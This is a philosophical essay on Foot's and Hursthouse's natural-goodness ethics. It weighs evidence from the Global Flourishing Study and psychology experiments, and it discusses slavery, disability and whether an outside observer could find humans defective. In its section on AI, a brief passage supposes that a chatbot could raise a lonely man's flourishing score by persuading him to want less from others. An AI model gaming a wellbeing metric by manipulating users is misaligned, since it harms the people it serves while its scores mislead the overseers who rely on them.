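A doctor who asks a dying woman how much she wants to know learns only about her, but large surveys ask people all over the world a common set of questions. An outside observer might use the answers as evidence for a natural history of humans. The most ambitious survey is the Global Flourishing Study, which the polling company Gallup conducts for researchers at Harvard and Baylor University.

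*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reported the first wave, which covered 202,898 people in nationally representative samples from 22 countries and territories. Mainland China joined later, bringing the total to 207,919. Gallup tries to survey the same people about once a year so that researchers can see what precedes changes in their lives. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reported that 62% of them answered the second survey and 54% the third, for which the rate ranged from 13% in Hong Kong to 85% in China. A fourth wave is under way. Data from the first two waves have been publicly available since April 2026 (Baylor University, *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public*, 2026).

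The researchers count people as flourishing to the extent that "all aspects" of their lives are good, including the places and communities they live in. Their main index is narrower. It averages twelve answers, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Domain | What people rate |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Their satisfaction with life; how happy they usually feel |
| Health | Their physical health; their mental health |
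| Meaning | Whether what they do is worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose in life |
| Character | Whether they always act to promote good; whether they can give up some happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Whether they are content with their relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they would want |
| Finances | How seldom they worry about living expenses; how seldom they worry about safety, food or housing |

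In the first wave, Indonesia had the highest average score (8.10) and Japan the lowest (5.89). VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating the averages as a ranking, because people in different countries may understand the questions and use the scale differently. A country's position also depends on which questions are included. India comes 19th on the full index but 12th without the two questions about money.

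Comparisons within countries are more useful to a naturalist. Across the countries, average scores were about 7.0 for adults under 50, then rose with age to 7.36 at 80 and over. Earlier research, mostly on satisfaction with life, had found that the young and the old did better than the middle-aged, so young people may be doing worse than they used to. Married people scored higher than divorced people (7.34 against 6.85), but in India and Tanzania married people scored lower than those who had never married. People who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, and those who never attended averaged 6.86. Adults who remembered being abused as children had lower scores but were more likely to volunteer and give to charity.

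An observer who had written "humans do better married" would have to find out what is different about marriage in India. Field notes are supposed to prompt this kind of inquiry. But measurements of human flourishing mostly record how people think they are doing, whereas a naturalist studying wolves records what they do.

### Who could score well?

Suppose a girl's parents keep her out of school and teach her that curiosity is unbecoming in a woman. At forty she is healthy, has enough money, is fond of her sisters and has never wished for anything else. She could truthfully answer 9 to nearly all twelve questions. None of them covers whether she can read, follow an argument or make a decision her husband disagrees with. On Foot's theory, something may be wrong in her life that she has no reason to report, just as an oak with shallow roots can look sound in a sheltered garden. She could especially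 easily give a high score when asked whether her relationships are as satisfying as she would want, because she has learned to want little.

The questions about character have a different problem, which is that people can sincerely misjudge their own character. In the valley where families avenge their dead, a man who has just killed a cousin of his brother's murderer may sincerely say that he always acts to promote good, even when it is difficult. His neighbour, who spared the cousin and whom nobody now visits, may be less sure that he does. Even someone who fully admitted his vices could still get a high overall score. If he gave himself 0 on both character questions and 9 on the other ten, he would score 7.5, which is above the average in 17 of the 22 countries.

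Nieswandt and Hlobil (2019), in *Do the Virtues Make You Happy?*, distinguish personal well-being, which is being free of pain and want, feeling satisfied and having worthwhile choices, from flourishing, which is living in accordance with human nature. The index measures some parts of well-being reasonably well. VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge that it mainly measures the subjective side of flourishing. That side still matters. Hursthouse thinks that an account of flourishing that leaves out what she calls "the smile factor" has gone wrong.

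### The doctor's regimen

Hursthouse also makes a claim that surveys might be able to test. She thinks that the virtues are "the only reliable bet" for a good life, and that no other regimen would serve a person better. Arpaly, in *It Ain't Necessarily So*, quotes her comparison of the virtues with a regimen that a doctor recommends. A patient who stops smoking and exercises may still get lung cancer, and some smokers live to be a hundred, but neither fact shows that the doctor was wrong. Similarly, Hursthouse doesn't claim that virtue guarantees a good life or that it is necessary for one.

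Doctors can defend their advice by comparing many smokers with many non-smokers. The comparison with medicine suggests testing Hursthouse's advice statistically too, though she might not welcome this, given her doubts about what statistics can show about human life.

The repeated waves of the Global Flourishing Study have allowed one such test, of forgiveness. Cowden, Worthington and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal associations of dispositional forgivingness with multidimensional well-being*, compared people who said they often or always forgave those who had hurt them with people who rarely or never did. About a year later, the forgiving people scored slightly higher on the flourishing index. The standardised effect was 0.07, which the researchers call very small. Happier people may find it easier to forgive, so the researchers also controlled for well-being in the first wave. The effect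 on the index fell to 0.02, and the effects on happiness and life satisfaction fell to about zero. This stricter test could hide a real benefit if forgiving had made people happier before the first survey. The study also counts someone who always goes back to a violent husband as forgiving, and it is doubtful that this is a virtue.

Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures* (Choi, Cha and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 24,804 people in 28 countries and found that gratitude exercises raised well-being by 0.19 standard deviations. With an effect of this size, about 58% of people who did the exercises would be better off than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if the exercises did nothing. *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective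 well-being* (Coles, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested six short exercises on 10,696 people in 34 countries. Immediately afterwards, positive mood was higher by 0.37 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.12. The effects varied so much between countries that only the improvement in mood could be expected in a country picked at random. One of the researchers told Agência FAPESP that the exercises had little impact in Norway and Japan.

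For generosity, *What is Unique About Kindness?* describes experiments in which people told to spend money on others reported more happiness than people told to spend it on themselves. In other experiments, volunteers who did kind acts over several weeks became more satisfied with their lives than control groups did. But the evidence from spending is weaker than it sounds. When *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* repeated the best-known experiment, the original analysis showed no significant difference between the two groups. Only an additional analysis, using a more direct measure of happiness, significantly favoured spending on others.

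But doing something grateful or generous because a psychologist asks is very different from being a grateful or generous person. A virtue is a disposition that "goes all the way down", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* puts it. Researchers can't randomly assign people to have a virtue, so studies of lasting character have to compare people who already differ in character.

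*Prospective associations between strengths of moral character and health* followed 1,209 employees of a large American company, using their survey answers and insurance records. Those who rated their own character highly had 21–51% lower odds of later depression, depending on the aspect of character. They also reported slightly better mental health later (standardised effects of 0.05 to 0.12). Dorota Weziak-Bialowolska, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that participants rated themselves on statements such as whether they always act to promote good, which is also in the Global Flourishing Study. People who are becoming depressed often think badly of themselves, so a low rating could be an early sign of the illness.

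In *Are moral people happier?*, Sun, Wu and Goodwin measured moral character through other people's ratings instead of self-ratings. Friends and relatives rated American students for compassion, honesty, fairness, loyalty and similar traits, and Chinese engineers rated their teammates. The third group were people whom acquaintances had named as among the most moral, least moral or most average they knew. In Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others*, Jessie Sun writes that people with better reputations generally reported more happiness and more meaning in their lives, although the link with happiness appeared in only one of the student samples. She adds that this doesn't show which causes which. The studies also combined honesty with the other traits. Sun suspects that honest people are happier partly because they have less to hide, but her laboratory has yet to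 test this.

These studies give Hursthouse some support, since they show no sign that decency generally makes people less happy. But the benefit is tiny where researchers have controlled most carefully for how people were doing beforehand, and a doctor would not insist on a regimen based on evidence like that.

### Frank

Arpaly thinks Hursthouse makes her case too easy by comparing virtuous people with wicked ones, when most people are neither. Arpaly imagines Frank, who has a creative job, loves his partner and daughter, plays jazz with his friends, and is loyal to all of them. But he also leaves the dull work to his colleagues, takes some of the credit for what his subordinates do, lied to his first wife about his affairs, and avoids the news because injustice upsets him. He says he wouldn't trade his life for anyone's. Someone who smokes only at weekends has a good reason to stop for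 the sake of her health, but Arpaly can't see that Frank has a similar reason to become a better man for the sake of his happiness.

Hursthouse might reply that parents who want the best for their children teach them to be honest, as they teach them to eat vegetables. Arpaly answers that the same parents ask their children to lie for them, saying "tell them your dad isn't home".

The studies of reputation are inconclusive. If researchers asked Frank who knew him well, he would name his partner and his friends, who know him at his best. They might rate him as quite moral, and his happiness would then count as evidence for Hursthouse's view. His subordinates would be better judges, so the Chinese engineers are the more convincing sample. *Measuring Overall Moral Goodness* argues that conceptual and methodological difficulties limit measures of general morality more than measures of most other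 psychological traits.

Foot's theory could still be true whatever researchers find out about Frank. On her theory, a honeybee that doesn't dance is defective even if not dancing does it no harm. Nieswandt and Hlobil quote Geach's remark that "Men need virtues as bees need stings", although using the sting can kill the bee. They think that a coward who escapes torture by betraying a good cause may have calculated his own well-being correctly. If virtue turned out to make people slightly less happy, that would count against Hursthouse's regimen argument, but human beings would still need to trust one another. Nor would finding that a trait makes people happier do much to show that it is a virtue. If flatterers turned out to be happier than honest people, few of us would add flattery to the virtues.

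### From long lives to friendship

Suppose researchers follow a large group for forty years and find that people with close relationships live longer. An observer might try to derive a norm from this. It would first have to show that the relationships lengthen life, since healthy people may also find it easier to keep friends. Repeated surveys help with this. It would then look for what friends do that has this effect. Friends notice when someone has lost weight, drive him to the hospital and tell him when he is fooling himself. The observer now has something like Thompson's "in order that" and concludes that humans need friendship. By Thompson's rule for defects, a human life without friends is then defective.

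This argument moves from "people live longer with friends" to "people live well with friends" without any measurement to support that step. Women live longer than men in most countries, but nobody infers that being a man is a defect. Suppose the forty-year study had instead found that people with friends die younger, because friends encourage one another to drink. People would have learned that friendship can shorten their lives, and most would still have thought they needed it. Arpaly calls the importance of friends a truism too obvious to argue for. If she is right, the observer's evidence about longevity confirmed something that people already believed on other grounds.

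A different measure wouldn't close the gap. Two of the twelve questions in the flourishing index are about relationships, so people with good relationships will tend to score well whatever else is true of them. The researchers included those questions because they already thought relationships were part of a good life.

Applying the norm also requires a distinction the data don't capture, between lacking something good and having something wrong with you. A widow who has outlived all her friends lacks something good, but nothing is wrong with her, just as nothing is wrong with the swift deer that ran into the trap. Something is wrong with a man who has never seen the point of other people, but in a survey he and the widow would both report having no friends.

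### Building in the answer

Critics object that researchers build values into flourishing scales and then claim to discover them. Padgett and colleagues cite an exchange on this, including a 2025 article by Sarah Willen and colleagues, *Who gets to define flourishing?*, with a subtitle about disentangling social science from theology. For example, a churchgoer will probably find it easier to say that she understands her purpose in life than a cheerful atheist who thinks that life has none. Her answer raises her score on the index, and VanderWeele and colleagues then suggest that societies may be neglecting "spiritual pathways to flourishing". That question doesn't account for the whole religious difference, since people who attend services also do better on many other measures in the study, though they report slightly more pain and suffering.

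Defenders can reply that medicine does the same with health. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, which is not a neutral description of the body. Doctors had to regard blindness as bad before they could look for its causes, but they still discovered what those causes were. VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge that ideas of the good vary between cultures, and say they began with what seemed to be common ground.

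This is a good reply when people agree about the outcome, as they do about blindness. When they don't, medicine has the same problem. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and a survey at the time might well have found gay men less happy than other men. It would partly have measured how other people treated them. Foot could not object to a measure merely because it contains values, since her own standard for human beings has moral content. She would want to know whether they were the right values, which the answers to a questionnaire can't show.

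### What an AI could add

An AI could make much better use of these data than any one researcher. It could read every paper on them and work through the countries one by one. If marriage seems to do people less good in India, it could look for reasons in novels, court cases and the work of anthropologists. It could also recalculate each result with different questions left out, to see which conclusions depend on the choice of measure. That choice can matter even for a single question. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder* compares two common ways of asking people how good their lives are, and an observer would get a somewhat different picture depending on which one it used.

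But if nobody asked the woman whose parents kept her out of school what she is able to do, the AI can't learn this by recalculating her answers. It could propose a new question, but it would then have to judge for itself which abilities a human being needs.

Some AI researchers want to make human flourishing a goal for AI systems. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that work on AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm. A system can avoid every listed harm and still flatter its users or waste their time. The paper proposes that developers treat flourishing as "a technical target" when they choose training data, train models and test them. Its account of flourishing draws on VanderWeele's domains and cites the Global Flourishing Study.

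They see the danger that such a system could contain "hidden normative beliefs" and push everyone towards the same few values, so they want people and communities to decide what flourishing means for them. They also deny that an AI should satisfy every preference, appropriate or not. These two positions are hard to combine. If the families in the valley decide for themselves what a good life is, the system may end up helping them plan a killing, and if it refuses, it is relying on a standard they didn't choose.

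Another weakness of using survey scores as a target is that a system could improve people's answers without improving their lives. One of the twelve questions is whether a person's relationships are as satisfying as he would want them to be. A chatbot could raise a lonely man's score by helping him make friends, or by gradually persuading him to want less from other people.

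## Could an outside observer find that most humans are defective?

If most people had gradually learned to want too little from one another, a survey of their satisfaction would not reveal it. An outside observer might notice, and could tell humans something new about themselves. Foot's theory allows for such a discovery, because a statement about how a kind lives can be true even if most of its members live differently. But this also makes it hard to distinguish a fault that nearly everyone has from an ordinary part of human life.

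### Jellyfish and short sight

Thompson's naturalist writes in his monograph that the umbrella jelly lays hundreds of eggs, and that the egg grows into a polyp and then into an adult. Hardly any eggs have ever done this. If a sizeable share had, Thompson says, the seas would soon have been full of "gelatinous goo". He thinks the early deaths of most jellies don't refute the monograph. In a note to *Apprehending Human Form*, he says likewise that "manly wisdom about the bloody course of human history" doesn't refute the claim that humans are by nature just.

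He is right about the logic, but the two cases differ. Most jellies die because they starve, hit rocks or meet a predator. There may have been nothing wrong with an egg that a fish eats, whereas massacres are something humans do. We can also be sure that some jellies complete the life cycle, since every living jelly had parents that did. Every adult was once a baby that somebody fed and looked after, so we know that humans care for children, but nothing comparable shows that they are just to strangers.

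Short sight is a closer comparison. In some East Asian cities, about four in five school-leavers are short-sighted, and eye doctors still consider it a defect. They know what seeing into the distance is for, they can examine people who do it well, and they have found that spending too little time outdoors as a child is part of the cause. An observer who thought that most humans lacked justice would need similar evidence.

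### How rare is virtue?

Some philosophers, notably John Doris, have used psychological experiments to argue that few people have stable virtues. They are called situationists because they think behaviour depends much more on the situation than people expect.

In a 1972 experiment, Isen and Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones and had someone drop papers in front of callers as they left. Andreou (2006) reports in *Getting On in a Varied World* that 87.5% of people who found a dime helped pick up the papers, compared with 4% of those who found none. Only 41 people took part, though, and two attempts to repeat the experiment in the 1970s found no such effect.

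Being in a hurry also seemed to make people less likely to help. In 1973 Darley and Batson sent 40 theology students to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 26 of 40 people obeyed instructions to give a man what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts, even after he had stopped answering. Jerry Burger repeated part of a later version in 2009 and found only slightly less obedience, though he stopped everyone soon after 150 volts.

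The Stanford Prison Experiment is much weaker evidence. Researchers assigned 21 male students to play prisoners or guards for two weeks, but stopped after six days because the guards had become so cruel. One guard, who had called himself a pacifist beforehand, wrote on the fifth day about trying to force-feed a prisoner. But in 2019 Thibault Le Texier, drawing on the experiment's archives, reported that the organisers had coached the guards in how to treat the prisoners.

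These experiments suggest that many people are inconsistent, which is different from being wicked. Church Life Journal's *Neither Virtuous nor Vicious* concludes that full virtue and full vice are both quite rare. On Foot's theory, someone who is kind only when he has time lacks something that humans need, even if he is never cruel. An observer could therefore find most humans defective without finding them vicious.

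Defenders of virtue ethics often reply that they never expected virtue to be common. Lott's comparison of virtue with a craft fits this reply, since few people master a difficult craft. But Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, argues that virtue ethics does make substantive empirical assumptions about how people behave. The reply would fail if no upbringing could make anyone reliably kind, because "humans are kind" would then be as false as "wolves have wings".

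### Just, or just to their own?

Andreou accepts that a defect can be widespread, so her argument doesn't rest on immorality being common. She asks why we should assume that an inconsistent person is defective. A mother bird may bravely drive a predator from her nest and then do nothing while her older chicks kill the youngest. Birds that try to rear every chick don't necessarily raise the most, so a bird that protects her young only in some circumstances may be sound. Andreou thinks humans could likewise be sound while being just in some situations and unjust in others. Foot argues that humans need justice, but this doesn't rule out their needing some injustice too.

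An observer would therefore have at least two hypotheses to consider:

1. Humans are just, and most of them fall short.
2. Humans are just to their own group and cruel to outsiders when it pays, and there is nothing wrong with them for being so.

Both hypotheses fit a history that includes loyal friendships and massacres of neighbours, and counting more of either would not help the observer choose between them. The observer can't accept both hypotheses either, because Thompson's rule for joining judgments would then combine them into a description of a human who is both just and cruel to the same stranger.

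### The case of slavery

Slavery is a good test of the two hypotheses because it was widespread for thousands of years and many respectable people approved of it. The first hypothesis implies that slaveholders had a defect that their neighbours shared, while the second implies that they were living in a way characteristic of humans.

An observer could look at how slavery connects to the rest of human life. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, points out that a feature in a natural history must serve something else in the creature's life, and something else must serve it. Her example is a breed of sheep that farmers have to shear. Short wool keeps the sheep cool in summer, but nothing else about the sheep keeps its wool short, so "the sheep has short wool in summer" isn't part of its natural history. Slavery would pass this test, since it served the owners' wealth, and patrols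 and whips served slavery. But Moosavi adds that features must also contribute to something good in the life of the kind, and the two hypotheses differ on whether slavery does.

The observer could also ask what slavery did to enslaved people. In the American South, the law didn't recognise their marriages or contracts, and an owner could sell their children. Unlike the dying mother in Foot's example, a dying enslaved mother couldn't rely on a friend's promise to bring up her child, because the friend had no power to keep it. These are facts about human interests, which Isserow regards as an empirical matter. Isserow also argues that a naturalist can distinguish perverse moral frameworks from legitimate ones on principled grounds. But someone who held the second hypothesis could admit all the harm, say that it fell on outsiders, and point out that the older chicks also harm a member of their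 own species.

Practices of blame and repair might show what slaveholders thought. An owner who cheated another owner might have to apologise and pay him back, but he rarely had to do either when he wronged a slave. This fits the second hypothesis. However, slaveholders also wrote many books arguing that slaves were naturally inferior, or were happier than free workers, which suggests they thought cruelty to outsiders needed an excuse. They were often answering abolitionists, though, so the books may show only that they felt accused.

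Enslaved people often said that slavery was a wrong and not just a misfortune. They were human too, so an observer has as much reason to consult them as to consult their owners. But their testimony isn't decisive either. Many freed slaves in ancient Rome went on to own slaves, so some of them may have objected only to being enslaved themselves.

Children's upbringing gives the observer firmer evidence. In his *Narrative* (1845), Frederick Douglass describes a woman in Baltimore who had never had a slave before he came. She began teaching him to read, but her husband stopped her, and she later became harsher than he was. Douglass wrote that she had first needed "some training in the exercise of irresponsible power". So at least some people had to learn to be cruel to slaves.

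However, people also have to learn justice, and on Callicles' view this turns them into what Thompson calls human bonsai. Thompson says we can judge which upbringings are sound only by relying on our own judgments about what makes sense. But whether or not Callicles is right, humans need some of the virtues and don't need slavery. Nobody can bring up a child to act for reasons without some patience and self-control, as Hacker-Wright argues, whereas children grow up well in societies without slaves.

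### Could human life go on like this?

Foot also asks whether a way of life could sustain itself. As she reads Nietzsche, he holds that no kind of action is right or wrong in itself. Mac Cumhaill, in *Depicting Human Form*, quotes her reply that anyone who wants to teach this to children must think about "how human life could be carried on". Adults teach children not to steal or kill largely by forbidding these actions, and Foot doubts that human life could go on without such teaching. Hursthouse goes further in a passage that Andreou quotes, saying that people with no moral training would not bother about their children, who would all die of neglect.

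This is a good argument against the idea that humans could live without any justice. It is much weaker against the second hypothesis, because people who are just only to their own group still bring up their children, and Roman slavery lasted for centuries.

Some slave societies did fail the test of sustainability. On many Caribbean sugar islands, more enslaved people died than were born, and planters kept buying captives from Africa to replace them. A society that depends on people raised elsewhere to replace its dead can't be a model for how humans in general live. But the enslaved population of the United States grew even after Congress banned the import of captives. If sustainability were the only standard, the observer would have to condemn the sugar islands and approve of Virginia, which can't be right.

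The requirement may be more useful for problems that build up slowly. Mac Cumhaill suggests that for Foot, caring about the future is a kind of virtue. Each generation of farmers in a village might lose a little soil, not worry about it, and teach their children to farm the same way. An observer with five hundred years of records could see that the village was ruining its land, even if everyone who had lived there was content.

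The evidence shows that humans don't need slavery and that it takes away what enslaved people need. To conclude that slaveholders were defective, the observer still has to judge that an outsider's need is a reason to help him, or at least not to enslave him. The slaveholders' own behaviour supports this judgment. They trusted enslaved women with their babies and punished enslaved men for crimes, so they treated enslaved people as people who could be relied on and blamed. A Roman master could free a slave and often make him a citizen, although the man himself had not changed. It is hard to see what about him made it acceptable to whip him one day and not the next. I think this makes the first hypothesis more plausible, but it is an argument about reasons, not a further observation.

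### When doctors got it wrong

In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright claimed that a disease he called drapetomania made slaves run away. A slave who fled could look ill to someone who thought slavery was a normal part of human life. Glackin mentions this diagnosis in *Three Aristotelian Accounts of Disease and Disability*, as part of a broader attack on theories like Foot's. Psychiatrists made a similar mistake about homosexuality, which the World Health Organization listed as a disease until 1990. This history is the most serious reason to worry about an observer that tells people they are defective.

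Glackin argues that whether a condition is bad for someone depends on their surroundings. He quotes Ray Aldred, a philosopher with muscular dystrophy, who describes a trip to Las Vegas with friends. His friends trudged between the buildings in scorching heat, while he turned up the speed of his wheelchair and arrived in much better shape. Many Deaf people, who have their own languages and literature, see themselves as a linguistic minority. Glackin says that on their view, a Deaf person is no more a deficient human than a French speaker from Quebec is a deficient Canadian.

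Glackin also denies that biology makes the species the right standard. Living things vary almost without limit, and each belongs to many groups. Foot tried to answer someone who asks, "But what if I do not care about being a good human being?" Glackin thinks she should worry more about someone who wants to be a different sort of human being.

Hursthouse (2002), one of Foot's defenders, considers in *Virtue Ethics vs. Rule-Consequentialism* whether her own theory makes homosexuality a vice, since one of its four ends is the continuance of the species. She answers that homosexuality isn't a character trait, so it can't be a virtue or a vice. This is true but rather narrow, because her theory also evaluates desires. It seems better to say that gay people can have the love, friendship and family life that humans need. Foot had already said that choosing not to have children need not be a defect.

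Disability is harder for the theory, because Thompson's rule implies that a deaf person's hearing is defective. Defenders can reply that this judgment is about the person's ears, whereas Hursthouse assesses only character when she asks whether someone is a good human being. If Hlobil and Nieswandt are right that Foot posits no obligation to be a good human being, deaf people also have no duty to acquire hearing.

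Alvarez, in a thesis on Foot, argues that the problem remains even without such a duty. If humans need physical capacities to flourish, and their needs give them reasons to act, then the view implies that a deaf person has a reason to seek hearing, even though she may not have one. Alvarez would give up natural-historical judgments to avoid this result. A less drastic answer is that people can meet the same need in different ways. A deaf child, for example, can meet the need for a language by learning a sign language.

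Moosavi would also stop judging individuals by the natural history of their species, because she thinks this standard misjudges those that have adapted in unusual ways. In 1942, for example, the Dutch anatomist E. J. Slijper described a goat that was born without usable front legs. It learned to hop on its hind legs, and its spine and muscles developed to suit. Goats don't normally have spines like that, but this goat was better off with one. Moosavi would instead ask how a feature contributes to the life of the individual that has it. This works well for the goat, but as a standard for human character it would need some way to find fault with a slaveholder whose whole personality suited life on a plantation.

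Critics also accuse Foot of conservatism. Mac Cumhaill cites Tom Whyman, who thinks Foot makes the human good the same for everyone who has ever lived. Mac Cumhaill replies, as Congdon does in *Changing Our Nature*, that Foot allows a species to change, and cites her comparison of a natural history to a still from a moving picture. This reply shows that the theory permits reform, but someone applying the theory could still mistake his neighbours' customs for human nature, as Cartwright did.

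### A fault that everyone shares

Being an outsider could help an observer avoid Cartwright's mistake, because the observer would have no stake in slavery and could compare many societies. If people in one valley kill their enemies' cousins and people in the next valley don't, the observer can see that human life doesn't require such killing. But if a vice is common to every society, there may be no healthy group to examine, whereas with short sight there are people who see well.

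Distance could also lead an observer to mistake a vice for human nature. If Leslie is right about striking dangers, people may accept a statement such as "Muslims are terrorists" (one of Glackin's examples) on very little evidence. Historians and journalists also write far more about wars than about common acts of honesty, such as returning something borrowed. An observer that learned about humans from their writing might conclude that they are violent by nature and only sometimes behave well.

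Most people today may share a vice in how they treat animals. Hursthouse says that compassion may well require people to be vegetarian. An observer might go further and say that most humans are callous towards animals, much as most Romans were towards slaves. Neither the fact that nearly everyone eats meat nor the observer's intelligence would be enough to settle whether the observer is right.

Jordan (2016), in *Ethical Naturalism and the Justification of Claims about Human Form*, thinks that Foot's followers owe an account of how anyone can be justified in trusting their moral norms. On his own coherentist account, beliefs gain support from how well they fit together. People could then check the observer's diagnosis by asking whether it fits what they already think about cruelty to dogs. If it didn't, they would still have to decide which belief to give up.

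They could also ask whether the practice depends on people not knowing about it. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and several American states have more recently restricted undercover filming on farms. A practice is suspect if people can support it only while they don't look at it. But many people would rather not watch surgery, so this is a reason to investigate further, not proof.

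People should have a say in a diagnosis that concerns them. Cartwright could have asked runaway slaves why they ran, and psychiatrists could have taken gay people's word that they were in love. When the observer says that nearly everyone is callous, the people accused have a motive to disagree, so what the victims would say matters more. Enslaved people could speak for themselves, but when the victims are pigs, someone has to judge from their behaviour how they are faring.

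Researchers could also test the observer on a question about which most people have since changed their minds. They could train an AI only on texts written before 1600 and ask it what was wrong with the societies it had read about. If it saw nothing wrong with slavery, people would have little reason to trust it about faults they share now. If it did condemn slavery, it might only be repeating one of the few early critics, such as Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop who attacked slaveholding. Even that would be impressive if it could explain why Gregory was right when so many other dissenters were wrong.
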